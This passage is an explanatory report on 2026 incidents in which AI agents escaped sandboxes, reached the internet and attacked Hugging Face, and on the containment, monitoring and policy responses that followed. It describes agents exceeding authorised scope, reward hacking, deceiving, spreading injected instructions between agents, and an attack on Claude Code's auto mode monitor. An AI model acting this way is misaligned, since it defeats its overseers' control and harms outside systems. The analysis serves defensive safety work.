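OpenAI already had sandboxes, network controls and an internal package service. It set stricter or looser network rules for different kinds of work, balancing security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its monitoring did not cover the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

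### What the companies have changed since

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models, along with some of its riskier training environments. Before restarting its internal tests, it added a classifier that watches for an agent aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

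Anthropic then searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach something forbidden outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It was still fixing them at the end of August.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same practices as its own staff. Internet access is blocked by default, and testers check this before every test. They also confirm that the task can be solved. The prompt should state a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the agent goes outside the permitted scope.

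OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run inside virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and a second, independent set protects the wider cluster of computers. High-risk work may not reach the internet, even through another service. The only exception is a controlled service that supplies stored web pages. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. These measures address the route the agents took in July.

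*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring, which now has several stages. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

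If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run should stop about an hour after the system first detects it. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert.

The new arrangements failed in part on 20 September, when OpenAI's search agent reached the live internet from an environment that should have offered only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the run safe because it assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch the model if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the model.

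OpenAI then strengthened its network limits again. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments, and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to get past the new boundaries. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring all internal tool use by its models. If a research model gets online, the system now pauses the work automatically. The company does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

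OpenAI also has a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That should be an improvement on September, when a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot. But the 35 seconds start only with the instruction, and most of the delay in July came before that point.

### What is still only promised

OpenAI's August report lists its security measures under "Changes made", but several were unfinished. The company was still developing automatic security tests, a tool for halting test runs across the organisation, and a way to end a run when on-call staff do not respond. By November it had Control Room, and teams of its models were testing the barriers. The automatic pause covered models that got online, but EconoTimes does not report whether other serious alerts also stop a run if nobody answers them.

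A more ambitious promise concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this in late September, and it said that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power was a distant aim.

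At the end of August, Anthropic was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also planned an independent review with METR and separate practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards.

Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies. A promise with a measurable target, such as an alert within 30 minutes, is at least easier for an outside reviewer to check than a promise to strengthen security.

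### What isolation does not settle

A sandbox determines what an agent can reach, but not what it may do with that access. CoSAI gives the example of an AI assistant in Australia that was trying to book a gym class. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking system and used it to cancel a stranger's reservation, which nobody had asked it to do. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because the assistant needed the booking system to do its job.

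CoSAI proposes making permissions more specific. A permission to cancel bookings should state whose bookings the agent may cancel and under what conditions, and a system outside the agent's control should check these limits every time.

The Australian guidance makes a similar point with a hypothetical agent that installs security updates. An employee asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the company gave it broad access to change files. It needed some of that access to install updates, but it didn't need to be able to delete logs.

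### An agent that updates a customer database

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to update delivery addresses. Customers log in and explain the change in their own words, such as sending one order to a sister's house and everything after that to a new flat. The shop has a reason to use an agent because such requests would be hard to handle with a simple form.

The Australian guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading might rule out the job, since home addresses are personal data. If the shop goes ahead, it should make the job as low-risk as it can.

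The shop runs the agent in a sandbox that can contact only the AI provider and a small program called a gateway, which stands between the agent and the database. The gateway holds the database password and the identity of the logged-in customer. It gives the agent a token that works only for that customer's record and expires after ten minutes. The table shows what the agent can do at each step.

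| Step | What the agent may do | What it may not do | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Read one customer's message | Open other customers' messages | No |
| Look up the record | See that customer's name, address and open orders | See payment details or other records | No |
| Change the address | Replace the address on the record or on an open order | Delete anything or change other details | Only if an order worth more than $500 is waiting |
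| Finish the job | Mark the request as done | Send email or contact any other address | No, the shop's own system sends the customer a confirmation |
| Deal with a problem | Return the request to staff and stop | Give itself more access | A person takes over |

The shop's staff decide in advance which changes need approval. The Australian guidance says the people who design or run the system should make this decision, never the agent. The gateway enforces the $500 rule and records the old address in a log that the agent cannot change.

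If the agent misreads a message, one customer ends up with a wrong address. The customer may notice the error in the confirmation, and staff can restore the old address from the log. If a message contains a hidden instruction to collect every customer's details, the agent can still see only one record through the gateway. If the record is locked and the agent can't make the change, it can return the request and stop.

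An agent might instead repeatedly request records it isn't authorized to see. The gateway refuses each request, and after three refusals it cancels the token, stops the agent and alerts the person on duty.

The gateway also counts changes across all jobs. The shop usually handles about 200 a day, so the gateway blocks further updates once the day's total reaches 300. A faulty new model could corrupt at most 300 addresses in a day, and staff could restore them all, though some parcels might already have gone to the wrong place. If the shop had given the agent its main database password, the same fault could have damaged every record.

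The gateway can't check whether a new address is correct. Because the agent has permission to write addresses, some mistakes will get through, and the shop has to decide whether it can accept a few lost parcels. If it can't, it could start by giving the agent read-only access and having it suggest changes for a person to enter. Anthropic says that companies can use an agent much more widely when it can only read a database than when it can change live data.

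### Slower development and extra computing

AI developers have published more about delays than about any other drawback of stricter security. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, and wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In mid-August, many jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure environments. The second pause, after the September escape, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes.

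OpenAI paused partly because it wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended, so the pauses don't show how much delay containment alone would cause.

Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce their output, though the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work. The online shop would need much less, because its gateway applies fixed rules and doesn't need a second AI model.

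Isolation itself may add comparatively little overhead. NVIDIA says the extra computing for a virtual machine is often modest next to what the language model needs.

### Engineering time and blocked work

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring drive, and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic does not give the total time spent, but two months per engineer would add up to 25 years of engineering time.

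Strict limits can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. The company then moved the part that runs the agent out of the machine, but the code the agent writes still runs inside it. Claude can now help the user fix the machine when it fails to start, and Anthropic says the change had little effect on security.

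Controls sometimes block legitimate work. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. That is a small nuisance in a short task, but an agent that runs 1,000 harmless commands would be wrongly blocked about four times. A stricter version might catch more overeager actions, but it would probably also interrupt more useful work.

### More approvals

NVIDIA recommends asking a person for approval each time an agent would go outside its normal limits, even if someone has approved the same action before. This stops one reasonable approval from becoming permanent permission, but the extra requests add to approval fatigue.

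The staff time this design requires depends heavily on how many changes a person must approve. If each check takes two minutes, checking all 200 changes would take nearly seven hours a day. If only the 5% that involve an expensive order need approval, staff check ten changes in 20 minutes. The shop can let the other 190 through without approval because the gateway limits the damage they can do.

### Pressure to grant exceptions

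Every blocked task gives someone a reason to ask for wider access. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions, and the activity looks legitimate in the logs.

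Some exceptions are justified. Under its new rules, OpenAI lets some research work fetch live web pages, but it decides case by case and applies the same security controls. Anthropic allows for tests that need the internet and works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope.

The pressure will probably grow as agents improve. Anthropic argues that companies lose more by not using agents as agents become able to do a whole team's work. A company that refuses every exception gives up some of that work, while one that grants exceptions permanently may end up with an agent like the one in the purchasing example. The Australian guidance recommends limiting each permission to the resources, actions and time that a job needs. For example, the shop could let its agent make 2,000 changes on the day a large customer moves offices,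 then return the limit to 300 the next morning.

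## Is better containment enough, or must the agents' motives change?

Better containment would have prevented most of the incidents of 2026. It will probably not be enough for more capable agents, or for agents whose work requires them to exchange messages with others. Changing what agents are inclined to do would help in both cases, but training has not yet done this reliably enough for companies to relax containment.

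In this debate, an agent's motives are whatever its training has made it tend to pursue, whether or not it feels anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* cites Salvatore Stolfo's remark that none of the models "went rogue", because they were pursuing the goals people had given them. If he is right, developers need to change how an agent treats a limit that keeps it from its goal, since there is no malice to remove.

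### Ordinary security failures

In October 2026 the trade publication CSO Online interviewed half a dozen cybersecurity professionals about the break-outs since July. *The Agents Didn’t Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a summary on a partly bot-written blog, reports that the interviewees rejected misalignment as the cause and blamed AI developers for skipping basic security.

Security leaders at the Black Hat conference had told Axios much the same in August. They said an agent going beyond its test environment was nothing new, but they were surprised that AI developers were only now running into the problem and lacked the controls to see it in real time. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Robert Costello of Merlin Group said he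 would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for systems that assume human error.

Several of these critics run companies that sell security products, so they have a financial interest in this diagnosis. But OpenAI's own account supports it. The company gave isolated agents a shared credential, let a suspicious run continue after an alert, and reconnected a compromised service to both the agents and the internet.

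Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, went further. He believes an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have made this kind of escape, and that the event is "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". He wrote this on 22 July, five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and no one has reported testing his claim. If he is right, the attack succeeded against poor containment and is therefore poor evidence that agents can now defeat good containment.

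Executives may also have chosen speed over security. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no further security measures followed.

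Anthropic at first judged its own incidents similarly, saying in July that they were closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, though the distinction was not perfectly sharp. It thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. It also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

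The main difficulty for this position is that models behave differently in the same environment. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, only the model trained to reward hack carried it out, although every model had the same easy openings. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation in September.

A break-in of this kind needs both a way in and an agent that will use it. Removing either would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the dispute over its root cause has no single answer. A more useful question is which one a developer can remove more reliably.

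Some cases had no broken boundary to repair. Bhushan (2026) observes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents at the UK's AI Security Institute could do more than anyone had authorised. The institute arguably should have allowed access to only the few sites its agents needed for downloading tools. That restriction works for a hacking test, but an agent that handles correspondence has to be able to write to people.

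### A "losing battle"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Sabin that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes against today's agents, but in six months its agents will be much more capable. If they still have the motives the agents had in July, they will try their hardest to find whatever holes remain.

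Her argument depends on how fast security improves compared with agents' ability to find openings. Suppose a company removes 90% of the openings that its current agents could find. If the next model can find ten times as many as those agents still can, the company has as many openings to worry about as before. Training that made agents one-tenth as likely to use an opening would offset the same increase in skill, without the company having to find any flaws.

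Some evidence suggests that ordinary defences are falling behind. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits, whose author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. At OpenAI, an agent found a gap in a restricted training environment in September, after two months of security work.

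But neither case shows that containment must fail. A product built for general use has many features that a sandbox doesn't need, and engineers can remove them, since each one could contain a flaw. Developers can also use their strongest models to search for weaknesses before an agent has a reason to, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. And the developer, not the agent, chooses when a run starts and ends and which services it can reach.

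The defender's advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the developer has to close every serious opening while an agent needs only one. A model searching for openings may also miss some that its successor finds. Cotra's prediction is most convincing for a developer that trains a new, stronger model every few months and runs it in an environment that engineers tested against the previous one. An online shop that gives an agent access to one customer record at a time has much less to defend.

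Complete isolation can also defeat the purpose of a test, because testers want to know what models can do in the real world and may not learn that from a sealed copy. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes specialists debating whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet on purpose, which would be a major change for an industry that has isolated dangerous software for a generation. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of such tests against the risk.

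### Separate sandboxes with a shared channel

The cryptographer Matthew Green raises a problem that would remain even if every sandbox worked perfectly. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, but he adds his own comparison between OpenAI's message board and the spread of a computer worm, a harmful program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

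A worm made of text would need a message that takes over the agent that reads it and an agent that passes the message on. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on the shared package service came close to providing both. According to a passage Willison quotes, the instructions in those notes "changed what the recipients did", even though each agent had its own sandbox.

Green then asks the reader to imagine email, Slack, WhatsApp and shared documents in place of the package service, and personal agents set up by different people in place of the training runs. Each person's agent may have its own sandbox, but all of them read messages and many can send them. OpenAI could close its message board because the agents didn't need it, but a personal assistant is of little use if it can't read email or open shared documents.

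Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on hidden instructions that copy themselves. Nobody had seen such an attack outside a test when Green wrote in September.

Whether one would spread widely depends on how many further agents each affected agent affects. Suppose its messages reach 30 other agents, and 2% of those obey the instruction and pass it on:

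30 × 0.02 = 0.6 new agents for each affected agent.

Each round is then smaller than the last. An outbreak that began with 100 agents would reach about 150 more and die out. If 5% obeyed, the result would be very different:

30 × 0.05 = 1.5 new agents for each affected agent.

Now each round is 50% larger than the last, and the tenth round alone would affect about 5,800 agents. The company could stop the growth through containment, by halving the number of agents each one can reach, or by using a model that obeys such instructions less often. It could also cut both the reach and the rate of obedience by a fifth, to 24 agents and 4%, which gives 0.96, so the outbreak would still die out. The figures are invented, and real agents vary much more in how many contacts they have, but containment and training can each make up for a shortfall in the other.

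OpenAI's case may overstate the danger for personal agents. Its agents were mostly copies of one model, stuck on similar impossible tasks, so they had reason to use one another's advice. Someone's travel assistant has little use for a note from a stranger's tax assistant. But an attacker could write a note specifically to appeal to the travel assistant, whereas the notes on OpenAI's board began as one agent's request for a missing file.

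Containment can still limit the harm from each affected agent. An outbreak would spread more slowly if assistants could draft emails but needed their owners' approval to send them to new addresses. However, owners may approve these requests without reading them, and a message from a colleague's agent would come from a familiar address.

### The limits of training as a remedy

If agents break limits because training rewarded them for it, the natural remedy is to train them differently. Developers have had some success. Mythos 5.2 reached outside a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic has not shown how much of the improvement came from training aimed at this behaviour.

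Training can fail outside the situations it covers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore learn to respect limits in tasks its developers anticipated and still break them in unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's search agent escaped in September during a run that penalised escapes.

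It would help if developers could read a model's motives directly. The same update says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is becoming practical. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A second model that checks the agent's actions has limits too. In August the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code's auto mode and said the attack worked 80% of the time. Willison reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command it used to do so. Rehberger advised running unattended agents inside a sandbox with restricted network access and no valuable credentials.

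Training the leading companies' models well would also not change other models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by three to six months. People can sometimes remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and recalling the model after release is almost impossible. A business that uses such a model has to supply much of the protection itself. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, security executives told Alspach (2026) that even customers of the large developers should not assume that the built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

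### A failure of both

In its August report, OpenAI gave a broader diagnosis than the security professionals did, concluding that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Its best evidence is a preliminary finding that such behaviour could become much rarer under the instructions and harness used in its products, even though these fixed no flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI also decided to run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't plan to release, which matters because one such model drove the attack.

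In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment. He argues that the same controls stop an intruder whether it is a person or an AI agent. Where possible, he wants fixed controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, but he advises security teams not to dismiss model safeguards and standing instructions, because they can add another layer of defence.

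A sceptic could say that "both" is an easy answer because it lets a company avoid deciding what to fix first. It may also suit OpenAI, given its own security lapses, to describe the attack as an industry-wide problem. Anthropic's first explanation was convenient in the opposite way, because it put most of the blame on a test environment and little on the model the company sells.

Combining containment with changes to the agents' motives is more useful when each is used for what it does best. If a task doesn't require access to a database, a company should remove that access rather than depend on the agent's restraint. If a task requires sending email, no sandbox can tell a helpful message from a deceptive one, so the company has to rely partly on how the model behaves. It can still cap the number of messages and require a person to approve the few that could do serious harm.

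### Holding a model back

A developer that can neither contain a model nor trust its behaviour can choose not to release it. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after internal tests found "critical" hacking abilities that the company could not control.

In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This time the main reason was the model's behaviour. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

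The decision shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of how a model behaves. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the extra time produced that result.

Withholding a model protects customers, but it protects outsiders less if the developer keeps using the model internally, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A model too risky to sell therefore needs especially strong containment wherever its developer still runs it. A developer that can't provide that containment may have to stop training the model.

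### Common rules

Each of these precautions takes time, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. The reply OpenAI's executives reportedly gave worried employees shows how a release date can outweigh a warning. Cotra wants common rules that are "enforced uniformly and fairly". She told Sabin that AI companies, researchers and governments urgently need a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

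The United States has started with voluntary commitments. The White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These standards could make it harder for a company to ignore its staff, since an outside auditor can ask what happened after an alert. But a voluntary agreement among six companies falls short of the uniform enforcement Cotra asked for. For example, it doesn't bind foreign developers of open-weight models.

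State officials have used their existing powers. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, according to a news report on OpenAI's findings. Officials can use such demands to obtain facts that a company has not published, but only after the damage has occurred.

Internal controls are also easier to standardise than motives. An auditor can check whether a test environment is offline, whether someone answers alerts at night and whether a company can stop a run. Auditors have no comparable check for an agent's motives, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. A standard could still require developers to measure how often their models, including those used only internally, break limits, and to repeat the measurement after each major round of training.
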